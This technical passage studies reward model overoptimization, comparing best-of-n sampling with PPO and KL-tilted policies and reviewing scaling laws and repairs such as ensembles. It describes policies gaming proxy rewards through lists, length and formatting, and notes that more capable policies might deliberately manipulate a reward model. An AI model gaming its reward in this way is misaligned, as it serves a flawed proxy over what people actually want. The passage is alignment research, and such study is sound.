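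Policy size made little difference. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence and its proxy–gold gap was almost the same. If this held for other sizes, a developer could run the test on a small policy and apply the result to a large one. However, the experiment covered only two sizes, and later evidence gives some reason for doubt. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies against a reward model that reasons before giving its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, and the two smaller ones around step 460, near the end of the run. These figures are training steps, not nats of KL divergence, so the two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other.

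"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns that its laws might break down for policies capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, which the models in the experiment were too weak to do.

### How the choice of n can reverse an order

Under best-of-n, α and β both vary between reward models, so two gold curves can cross. Suppose reward model P has α = 1.0 and β = 0.30, as in the earlier example, and reward model Q has α = 0.8 and β = 0.15. P improves the answers faster at first, but Q can be optimized further before the gold score starts to fall.

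| n | KL divergence | Gold reward with P | Gold reward with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 nats | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 1.8 nats | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.2 nats | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 0.66 | 1.06 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 0.16 | 1.03 |

The curves cross where the two formulas are equal:

$$d = \frac{\alpha_P - \alpha_Q}{\beta_P - \beta_Q} = \frac{0.2}{0.15} = 1.33$$

The curves cross at 1.8 nats, or n of about 15. A test at n = 4 would favour P, and a test at n = 1,000 would favour Q by a wide margin. At n = 16, a common choice, the two differ by 0.004, which is too little for a test of ordinary size to detect. If one reward model had both the higher α and the lower β, the curves would never cross, and any n would rank the two models in the same order.

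The right n depends on what the developer plans to do. A developer who will serve users the best of four answers should choose P. There is more reason to trust Q for a long PPO run, although the best-of-n coefficients can't confirm that choice because PPO will have its own. In either case, the whole curve is more informative than one point on it. Between n = 15 and n = 64, P gains only 0.03 while Q gains 0.15, so the curve shows P's weakness well before its gold reward falls. Kim and colleagues summarize the whole curve as an area.

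### Later tests of the two laws

The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods it wasn't made for. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, applied it to direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods. These methods have no separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The team trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven strengths of KL constraint for each method. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

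This win rate rose and then fell as the constraint loosened, much as the gold reward does under PPO. Some loosely constrained runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest overoptimized the least.

The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but it did only about as well as a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence. That quadratic is the best-of-n formula, apart from a possible constant. The results therefore support using d, but they don't show which of the two laws is right. *RePO* (2025) replaced d with the average margin by which the policy favours preferred answers over rejected ones, and still reported an accurate fit. A formula with two free coefficients can fit many hump-shaped curves, so a good fit is not strong evidence that the variable on the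 horizontal axis is the right one.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the basic experiment using PPO and open models. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In the first round of training, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and ended up negative. The larger proxy gave better results across the methods compared. This agrees with the 2022 trend, though two sizes are too few to confirm a logarithmic law.

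They also provide a check on a prediction that Gao and colleagues had derived from their formula. Suppose a developer trains in k rounds, collecting new preferences and training a new reward model before each one. If every round covers a distance d/k with the same coefficients, and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

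Running k rounds instead of one then adds βd log k. With β = 0.25 and d = 4.06, the second round adds 0.70, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. Wolf and colleagues also found diminishing gains, with little improvement after three rounds for most methods. But the derivation assumes that each round continues from the policy the last one produced, and this approach worked worst in their experiments. Those policies overoptimized early and didn't recover, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting again from the base policy each round was the most reliable approach.

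The benefit of larger reward models has held up reasonably well under other training methods. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with online DPO, larger reward models, up to 14 billion parameters, generally led to better stories. Among the reward models that reason first, however, the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 1,507 Elo points, compared with 1,451 for the 14-billion-parameter model. The study doesn't test the formulas, because the surviving KL records had been smoothed and include negative values, which are impossible for a true KL divergence.

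Under both laws, the gold reward can have only one peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a similar theorem, which says that the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger, provided the policies shift steadily towards higher proxy reward. The theorem's only condition on the true reward is that it is bounded, which is not enough for best-of-n. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy's ranking and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average gold reward is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.99 at n = 5,000, so it changes direction twice. To rule this out, the theorem would need a further condition, for example that the gold reward rises and falls at most once along the proxy's ranking. Averages over many prompts may usually meet this condition,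 but a fall at moderate n doesn't prove that the gold reward will keep falling.

There is less evidence on GRPO. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a model trained for 80 steps on school mathematics with a reward that checked only the format of the answer. The model used the right format 97% of the time, but its accuracy improved only about a third as much as it did with a reward that checked the answer itself. The proxy reward was nearly at its maximum, while the gold reward was far behind but still above its starting point. The experiment was too short to show how the gold reward would have changed with more training.

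*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the 2022 comparison. The team used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They trained two policies, built on Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, against each of two reward models from the same two families. They chose reward models with equal accuracy, 79.8%. The gold reward was the average of the scores from two larger reward models.

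Neither method clearly showed the fall in gold reward that its law predicts. Under best-of-n, the gold reward was still not falling at n = 256, which is 4.5 nats from the starting policy. Under reinforcement learning, it levelled off, falling by at most 0.10 standard deviations, although the policies ended 112 to 261 nats from their starting points. The team attributes the plateau to its KL penalty, and an exploratory run with a weaker penalty showed a larger fall.

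The researchers also calculated the share of the proxy reward's gain that the gold reward did not match. A value of 0 means the gold reward rose as much as the proxy reward, and a negative value means it rose more.

| Policy | Reward model | Best-of-n at 4 nats | RL at 4 nats | RL at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
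| Llama | Llama | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

For the Qwen policy, best-of-n ranked the two reward models in the order they had at the end of training, but for the Llama policy it reversed that order. The reward models were hard to rank because they were matched for accuracy and finished close together, and one correct ranking out of two is no better than chance. Best-of-n did correctly predict that the Llama policy would have the larger unmatched share with either reward model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Llama policy's weaker starting point, which left less real quality to gain.

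Best-of-n also understated the final problem in all four cases. One reason is that 4 nats is very early in a reinforcement learning run. In a pilot, the policy had passed that point before the first scheduled measurement. Another is that training widened the proxy–gold gap in ways that selection hadn't. When the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model, formatting such as headings and bullet points accounted for none of the gap's growth at step 100 but 35% by the end. Under best-of-n, formatting never accounted for any of the growth.

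## Best-of-n compared with the ideal KL-limited policy

If best-of-n and PPO give different results for the same reward model, the two methods may target different policies, or they may target much the same policy and PPO may fail to reach it. To find out which, one can compare best-of-n with the policy that would perfectly optimize PPO's objective. That policy has an exact formula, so the comparison requires no training.

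### The target of KL-penalized training

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty tries to maximize the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. Liu, Shi and Sun distinguish this objective, which defines the target, from PPO, which only approximately solves for it. The exact solution is the tilted policy:

$$\pi_s(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{s\, r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

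Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and s sets how strongly the policy favors answers with higher reward. An extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability, relative to the others, by about 2.7 at s = 1 and about 20 at s = 3.

A rearrangement of the objective shows why no other policy does better. For any policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \tfrac{1}{s} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \tfrac{1}{s}\log Z - \tfrac{1}{s} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_s)$$

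The term with Z doesn't depend on π, and the last term is zero only if π is the tilted policy. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* proves that the same family of policies solves the problem when the KL divergence has a fixed limit instead of a penalty. At each divergence, the tilted policy has the highest possible average proxy reward.

With unlimited training, a run without a KL penalty, like the main PPO runs of Gao and colleagues, would end up producing only the highest-scoring answer instead of settling at a tilted policy. But at whatever divergence the run has reached, the tilted policy with the same divergence still gives the highest possible proxy reward.

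### Best-of-n is a tilt by rank

Best-of-n makes an answer at quantile u of the base policy's scores n·uⁿ⁻¹ times likelier, as the derivation of its KL divergence showed. Writing the power as an exponential gives

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\; n\,u^{n-1} = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{(n-1)\log u}}{1/n}$$

This is the formula for a tilted policy, with log u in place of the reward and n − 1 in place of s. Best-of-n is therefore the ideal KL-limited policy for a different reward, the logarithm of the quantile. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses the same density to put best-of-n and RLHF into one family of policies that reweight the base policy's answers by a non-decreasing function of the reward. Like the KL formula, this density assumes continuous scores without ties.

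The log of the quantile is −0.69 for the median answer, −0.01 at the 99th percentile and −0.001 at the 99.9th, and it never exceeds 0. So best-of-n suppresses poor answers much more strongly than it distinguishes between excellent ones. It never multiplies an answer's probability by more than n, whereas a tilt by the raw reward has no such cap.

The two policies are identical when the raw reward is the log of its quantile, up to a shift and a change of scale. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) proved in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that this is the only such case. In that case, the scores have a maximum and become exponentially rarer the further they fall below it.

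Other rewards can make the policies differ, because best-of-n ignores the size of the gaps between scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers. The table shows their probabilities under the base policy, best-of-4, and the tilted policy with the same divergence as best-of-4, 0.42 nats.

| Score of the answer | Base policy | Best-of-4 | Tilted policy |
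|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 75% | 32% | 47% |
| 0.164 | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| 0.820 | 5% | 19% | 34% |
| Average score | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Best-of-4 picks the middle answer half the time, though it scores only slightly higher than the common poor one. The tilted policy barely changes the middle answer's probability and instead raises that of the top answer, which scores much higher. Best-of-n gets close to the optimal curve only once n reaches about 50, when the sample nearly always includes the top answer.

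With just two possible scores, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this difference disappears. Both methods can then change only the total probability of a correct answer, so they give the same policy at equal true KL divergence.

### Normally distributed scores

Most reward models give many different scores, and a normal distribution is a convenient test case. If the base policy's scores are normal with standard deviation σ, a tilt of strength s raises their mean by sσ², leaves their spread unchanged and moves the policy (sσ)²/2 nats. Eliminating s gives

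$$\text{gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that this expression is a ceiling for every policy, including best-of-n, whenever the scores have sub-Gaussian tails, which are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For normal scores, the average gain of best-of-n is the expected maximum of n normal draws, and it comes fairly close to the ceiling:

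| n | KL divergence | Gain of best-of-n | Gain of the tilted policy | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 nats | 1.03σ | 1.13σ | 91% |
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 1.77σ | 1.92σ | 92% |
| 64 | 3.2 nats | 2.34σ | 2.52σ | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 94% |

The tilted policy would need 5.3 nats of KL to achieve the same gain as best-of-1,000, which uses 5.9. The tilt strength that matches best-of-n's KL grows slowly, from 1.9/σ at n = 16 to 3.4/σ at n = 1,000. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) makes strong assumptions to derive an approximate formula for the matching strength, which also grows roughly with the square root of log n.

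A small shortfall in reward also limits how different the two policies can be. A lemma in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* shows that if a policy respects the same KL limit and falls short of the optimal reward by ε, its divergence from the tilted policy is at most sε. At n = 1,000 this bound is 3.44 × 0.196, or 0.67 nats. That is small beside the KL limit of 5.9 nats, but restricting a policy to the better-scoring half of its answers produces about the same divergence.

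The two policies differ mostly in the spread of their scores. With σ = 1, the middle 95% of scores runs from 2.7 to 4.1 for best-of-1,000 winners and from 1.5 to 5.4 for the tilted policy's answers. If the reward model became worthless above a score of 4.5, this would affect about one best-of-1,000 winner in 300, but one tilted answer in seven. The gold rewards could then differ considerably, even with equal KL divergence and nearly equal proxy reward.

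Real scores may have a shorter upper tail than a normal distribution. Aouad and colleagues plotted the scores that a large reward model gave to 8,192 answers on each of four prompts. All four distributions had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0, and the distribution for which best-of-n and the tilted policy coincide has a skewness of −2. The four examples lie between these values, so the normal case probably overstates the difference between the two policies for such prompts, though skewness alone doesn't determine the shape of the extreme upper tail.

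### What the theorems assume

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* is the usual source for the claim that best-of-n and KL-limited reinforcement learning are equivalent. Its theorem applies to a language model that chooses each of m tokens independently and a reward that sums one score per token. If n = e^(mδ), where δ is the KL limit per token, the per-token divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy goes to zero as m grows.

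Each part of this result limits its use here. For a 400-token answer and δ = 0.05, n is about 485 million. Only the divergence per token has to vanish, so the total can stay large. For example, 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar removed the least realistic assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed window of earlier ones, as in a Markov chain. Their reward must still be a sum of local scores, whereas a reward model judges the answer as a whole.

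The paper that proved the original theorem also reports a numerical test with random probabilities and random rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two policies stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000, far below the 0.67 of the normal case. The choice of rewards may explain the small divergence. Each reward was the logarithm of a random number. If those numbers were uniform, the reward was almost exactly the log of its quantile, which is the one case in which the policies coincide.

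Mroueh gives a bound for finite n when all scores lie between −M and M:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_s) \le \sqrt{2\pi}\, M s \left(e^{2Ms}-1\right) \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For scores between −3 and 3, a matching strength of 3 and n = 1,000, the right-hand side is about 47 million nats, so the bound is too loose to be informative in a practical test. The matching strength also rises with n, which can make the bound worse. Mroueh also extends the reward ceiling to the gold reward, but for best-of-n this requires the proxy's error to stay within a fixed limit on every answer. A reward model with serious exploits either violates that condition or satisfies it only with a limit too large to be useful.

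Best-of-n comes closest to the optimal policy when the goal is win rate rather than average reward. Gui and colleagues ask which policy, at a given KL divergence, most often beats a fresh answer from the base policy, as judged by the reward model. The optimal policy tilts the base policy exponentially by the reward quantile u, while best-of-n tilts it by log u. Since log u is nearly u − 1 for answers near the top, the two policies are almost the same, and the win rate of best-of-n is within one percentage point of the optimum at every n, with the largest gap at n = 2. This is why they call best-of-n "essentially equivalent" to RLHF after a particular transformation of the reward. Ordinary RLHF doesn't apply that transformation, so the result doesn't show that best-of-n matches the target policy of PPO with raw scores.

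Best-of-n and the ideal policy also differ in how far they move on different prompts, which the single-prompt comparisons don't show. Best-of-n moves the policy about equally far on every prompt, however widely the reward model spreads its scores. When the KL limit applies to the average over prompts, the ideal policy is a tilt with one strength for all prompts, which moves the policy further where the scores vary more. If two equally common prompts have normally distributed scores with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, a tilt of strength 1 moves the policy 0.1 nats on the first and 2 nats on the second, and gains 2.13 points on average. Best-of-7 has about the same average divergence (1.09 nats against 1.06) but gains only 1.69 points.

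### The same law under best-of-n and tilting

Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n and tilting with trained reward models and a gold reward. Their starting point is a simple model of how much gold reward a policy can gain. A large collection of possible answers has independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ. Each answer has a probability p of being a suitable reply to a given prompt. The developer sees M comparisons between pairs of answers and may move the policy at most K nats. Whatever the training method, the average gain in gold reward is then at most

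$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The K part is the earlier ceiling for normal scores. The other part comes from counting the answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one outside this set yields only an average gold reward. At best, the policy picks the top answer among roughly 2pM candidates, and the expected maximum of 2pM normal draws grows with the square root of log(2pM).

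If p is 0.001 and M is 300,000, there are about 600 candidates, and the ceiling stops rising at 6.4 nats, where it is 3.58σ. Doubling the data raises it only to 3.77σ. The team also proved that when K and the amount of relevant data are both large, well-chosen comparisons and a suitable proxy bring the gain within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. However, the bound doesn't predict a fall in gold reward, and the model assumes that a comparison is informative only about the answers in it. Real reward models generalize to new answers, and the model represents this generalization only crudely, through p.

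A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. The team trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts from a 4-billion-parameter policy. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n, and the highest that tilting reached over a range of strengths.

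With noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak for all three proxy sizes, and the two methods differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. When the team added random noise that flipped a third of the labels, the line explained 95% to 96%. The exact shape is less certain for the smallest proxy, where log M without the square root fitted about as well. The experiment tests only the part of the bound that involves data, because it plots the peak against M, not K.

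For the tilting in this experiment, the team weighted each of the 8,192 stored answers in proportion to the exponential of its proxy reward, then calculated the weighted average of the gold rewards. They did no PPO or GRPO training and generated no new answers. They describe tilting as "an idealized form" of KL-regularized reinforcement learning and leave policy training to future work. The result shows that best-of-n and the ideal optimum respond to more data in the same way when both use the same answers. Each line had its own slope and intercept, so the good fits don't establish that both methods would rank a varied set of reward models alike.

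### Where the disagreement with training can come from

At the KL divergences it can reach, best-of-n approximates the ideal policy's average reward well, provided the scores are roughly normal or have a short upper tail. Trained policies are often further from the ideal. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* notes that best-of-n often gets more reward per nat than policies trained with sophisticated reinforcement learning methods.

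An experiment by Gui and colleagues shows that the choice of loss function can matter a lot even when the target policy is the same. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model to imitate best-of-8, using two loss functions, each with the best-of-8 policy as its exact solution. Training on only the winning answers barely improved the model. Training on the contrast between the best and worst answers improved it more, but tended to make very long answers more likely. Combining the two losses came closest to best-of-8. The experiment did not use PPO, but reinforcement learning can have the same target. *BOND*, for example, proposes an RLHF algorithm that trains a policy to match the best-of-n distribution.

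Much of the disagreement between best-of-n and real reinforcement learning must therefore come from training dynamics, from the much larger divergences that PPO reaches, or from the shape of the reward. A developer can check the shape without running PPO by reweighting the best-of-n pool exponentially, as Aouad and colleagues did. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that drawing one of n answers with these weights approaches the tilted policy at a rate of 1/n. If the reweighted pool and best-of-n rank the reward models differently, the shape or spread of the scores is responsible. If they agree with each other but not with PPO, the cause is more likely to be the training dynamics or PPO's larger divergence. The check cannot cover long runs, because reweighting 8,192 answers cannot move a policy more than log 8,192, or about 9 nats, from the pool.

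## Do repairs that work under best-of-n also work under PPO?

Researchers have published many ways to make reward models harder to exploit, and some tested their repairs under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Each of these papers compares several versions of a reward model, usually trained on the same data, under both methods, so it is a small test of whether best-of-n results predict reinforcement learning results. If a repair does well under best-of-n but PPO still exploits the repaired model, the prediction has failed.

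### Five reward models instead of one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Thomas Coste and three colleagues, repeats the 2022 OpenAI experiment with open models. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold reward. Because people often disagree about which answer is better, the team also made a noisy version of the training data with a quarter of the labels flipped.

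Each ensemble consisted of five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. The seed set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The team combined the five scores in three ways:

- The mean rule takes their average.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest.
- The variance-penalized rule takes the average and subtracts λ times the variance of the five scores.

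Suppose one member overrates an answer by E points while the other four agree on the right score. The mean rule then overrates the answer by E/5, and the worst-case rule doesn't overrate it at all. Under the variance-penalized rule the error is

$$\frac{E}{5} - \lambda\,\frac{4E^2}{25}$$

With λ = 0.5, this is never more than 0.125 points, and it turns negative once E exceeds 2.5. A policy can therefore gain very little from one member's mistake under the variance-penalized rule, while under the mean rule the gain grows with the mistake. If all five members overrate the answer by E, the variance is zero and the score is too high by E under all three rules.

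The team ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and variance-penalized rules showed no overoptimization, while the mean rule showed it only with noisy labels. The team found overoptimization hard to observe under best-of-n with clean labels, so it used noisy ones to replicate the OpenAI curves.

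The same reward models held up less well under PPO. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalized rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. A small penalty of 0.01 prevented it under both rules. A single proxy reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which left its policy with a noticeably lower gold reward. A developer who saw only the best-of-n curves could have concluded that either rule made the penalty unnecessary.

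Coste and colleagues also counted how often the gold model scored an ensemble's final answer above a single proxy's. These are the win rates with noisy labels, where 50% would mean that the ensemble made no difference:

| Size of each proxy | Rule | Best-of-12,500 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Mean | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| 7 million | Variance-penalized | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Mean | 72.3% | 56.2% |
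| 1.3 billion | Variance-penalized | 73.8% | 63.1% |

The variance-penalized rule came first at each size under both methods. The mean rule trailed it by only 1.5 to 3.6 points under best-of-n, but by 7 to 8 points under PPO. With the smallest proxies, the mean rule gave a clear benefit under best-of-n, but its 50.8% under PPO was too close to 50% to confirm one, since the standard deviation was 3.4 points.

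This may be because PPO under the mean rule moved the policy towards answers that some of the five members overrated and others didn't. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the variance between the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO under that rule, but only about 20% under the variance-penalized one.

The final answers also went wrong in different ways. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO against a single proxy named the right one, then repeatedly wrote that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines. Best-of-n with a single proxy returned one sentence that included an irrelevant remark about flights from San Francisco. Best-of-n could have returned a repetitive answer like PPO's only if the base policy had generated one.

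### Ensembles that differ from pretraining onwards

Reward models built on the same pretrained model may inherit the same mistakes. To test this at Google, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes and made five reward models from each. This let them build some ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and others whose members didn't.

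The tasks included summarizing Reddit posts and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant. People provided the preference labels for both, and the gold reward came from a larger T5 reward model trained on the same kind of labels. The team ran PPO separately at several KL penalty strengths. The table gives gold rewards for the smallest and largest reward models, and its ensembles average their members' scores. The PPO rows use the weakest penalty tested for each reward model size.

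| Task and size | Method | Single reward model | Ensemble, shared pretraining | Ensemble, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | Best-of-64 | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| | PPO | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | Best-of-64 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| | PPO | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| Conversation, 220 million | Best-of-32 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| | PPO | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
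| Conversation, 3 billion | Best-of-32 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| | PPO | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.65 |

Every row has the same order, and so do the results for the middle size. This is the best evidence among these studies that best-of-n can rank repairs correctly. The agreement is less complete at stronger penalties. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and a penalty of 0.03, for example, the ensemble with shared pretraining did slightly better on summaries than the one with separate pretraining (2.09 against 2.00). But the same penalty can lead to different KL divergences, and when the team plotted gold reward against divergence, separate pretraining consistently had the higher reward.

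Best-of-n predicted the right order but gave little idea of the size of the differences under PPO. On the conversation task, with the smallest reward models, the ensemble with separate pretraining beat a single reward model by 0.09 under best-of-32 and by 1.57 under PPO. The single model's policy reached 1.43 with a penalty of 0.1 but collapsed when the team weakened the penalty to 0.025. Even the better ensemble fell from 1.75 at a penalty of 0.05 to 1.22 at 0.025. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the difference between best-of-n and PPO to the much larger KL divergences that PPO reached.

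They also used best-of-n without a gold reward. One reward model picked the winners, and the others scored them. With 3-billion-parameter models and n = 64, a reward model gave its own winning summaries 2.88 on average. Reward models that shared its pretraining gave them 2.63, and those with separate pretraining gave them 2.35. The 0.28 gap between the last two averages measures the mistakes that come with shared pretraining. The reward models had nearly equal accuracy on held-out pairs, so measuring that accuracy would not have revealed the differences between them.

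### Errors that every member shares

Pretraining the ensemble members separately didn't make their mistakes independent. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that policies picked up in reinforcement learning even when the reward came from this more diverse kind of ensemble. In conversation, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

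Best-of-n could have revealed some of this. If a base policy writes lists 8% of the time, 93% of pools of 32 answers contain at least one, so a strong preference for lists would show in the winners. The fault might still not have shown in the gold curve, because the larger T5 model had learned from the same kind of data and may well have shared the preference. The team saw more overoptimization under PPO when it used a differently trained language model as the judge. With that judge, there was no significant difference between the ensembles under best-of-32 in conversation, but separate pretraining did much better under PPO.

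A simple decomposition explains what an ensemble can repair. Let each member's error on an answer be b + eᵢ, where b is common to all members and eᵢ is independent with an average of zero. The average of k members then has the error

$$b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

The second term shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many members, but b doesn't change with the number of members. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for the ideal KL-limited policy, though not for PPO. If the proxies are unbiased, the gold reward of the policy aligned to their ensemble converges to the best attainable value at a rate of 1/√k. Flawed preferences shared by the proxies limit the gold reward the ensemble can recover.

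How much diversity an ensemble needs is less clear. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave one reward model three output layers and used the lowest of their three scores. Under PPO, this did about as well as three separate reward models, even though the three outputs shared every earlier layer. The experiment didn't include best-of-n, so it can't show whether best-of-n would have predicted this result.

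### Keeping the reward model able to write

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, repaired a single reward model. Their starting point was that a new output layer begins with random weights, and training it can distort what the underlying language model has already learned. They therefore kept the old output layer, which predicts text, alongside the new one, which scores answers. Both read the same hidden states, the internal representation from which the model computes its output. The training loss combines the two tasks:

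$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

In the version that worked best, the text loss trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely, so the hidden states must stay useful for generating text as well as for scoring.

The team compared this with an ordinary reward model, ensembles of three, and two changes to the ordinary loss. The first change adds a margin, which requires the preferred answer to outscore the other by more than a set amount. The second, label smoothing, penalizes overconfident predictions. All the proxies learned from 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The team then used the same proxies for both best-of-n, up to n = 405, and one epoch of PPO.

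| Reward model | Gold reward under best-of-n | Gold reward under PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Regularized hidden states | Rises throughout | Rises along with the proxy reward |
| Ensembles and margin | Better than the ordinary model, worse than regularization | Starts to fall early |
| Ordinary | Lowest gains; with 7 billion parameters, falls at high n | Starts to fall early |

Best-of-n correctly predicted which repair would do best under PPO. With 7-billion-parameter proxies, regularization reached a gold reward of about 1.5 under best-of-n, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model, and it also did better under PPO. Best-of-n was less useful for predicting how the partial repairs would perform. Ensembles, especially those that took the lowest score, improved robustness under best-of-n, but Yang and colleagues report that the gold rewards of the baseline methods began to decline early in PPO training.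 They conclude that PPO tends to exploit the reward models more than best-of-n does. *GRAM* (2025), which proposes a generative reward model, reports the same early decline for its baselines under PPO.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Coste and colleagues, in which the worst-case rule worked, but their ensembles had five members. They saw a noticeable gap between ensembles of three and four, and little difference between four and five. The policies, data and training settings also differed, so ensemble size is only a possible explanation.

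The choice of n also mattered, because some baselines' gold rewards levelled off or fell only beyond a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to n of about 150. A test that stopped at 16 or 64 would have made the weaker reward models look safer than they were. With a quarter of the labels flipped, overoptimization became more severe for most baselines under both best-of-n and PPO, while the regularized model's gold reward peaked above 1.0 and didn't fall much afterwards.

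### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on robust reward models don't always test both methods. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace overoptimization to the size of the hidden states. The score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, and the overall size of the weights barely changes in training. To widen the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer, training therefore enlarges the hidden states, and their sizes become more and more uneven. The team adds a penalty to the usual Bradley-Terry loss, equal to the squared average score in each training batch B:

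$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\big(r(x_i,y_i^{\text{win}}) + r(x_i,y_i^{\text{lose}})\big)\right)^2$$

The penalty is zero for a batch with one score of 10 and one of −10, so it restrains extreme scores only indirectly. It still made the hidden states more stable on unfamiliar text in the experiments.

The main experiments measure how well each reward model's ranking of fixed answers agrees with a gold model's, then train policies with RLOO. They don't test best-of-n. For an ordinary reward model, the rank correlation was 0.71 on new prompts and fell to 0.59 when the answers also came from language models absent from the training data. Long training can also lead a policy to produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

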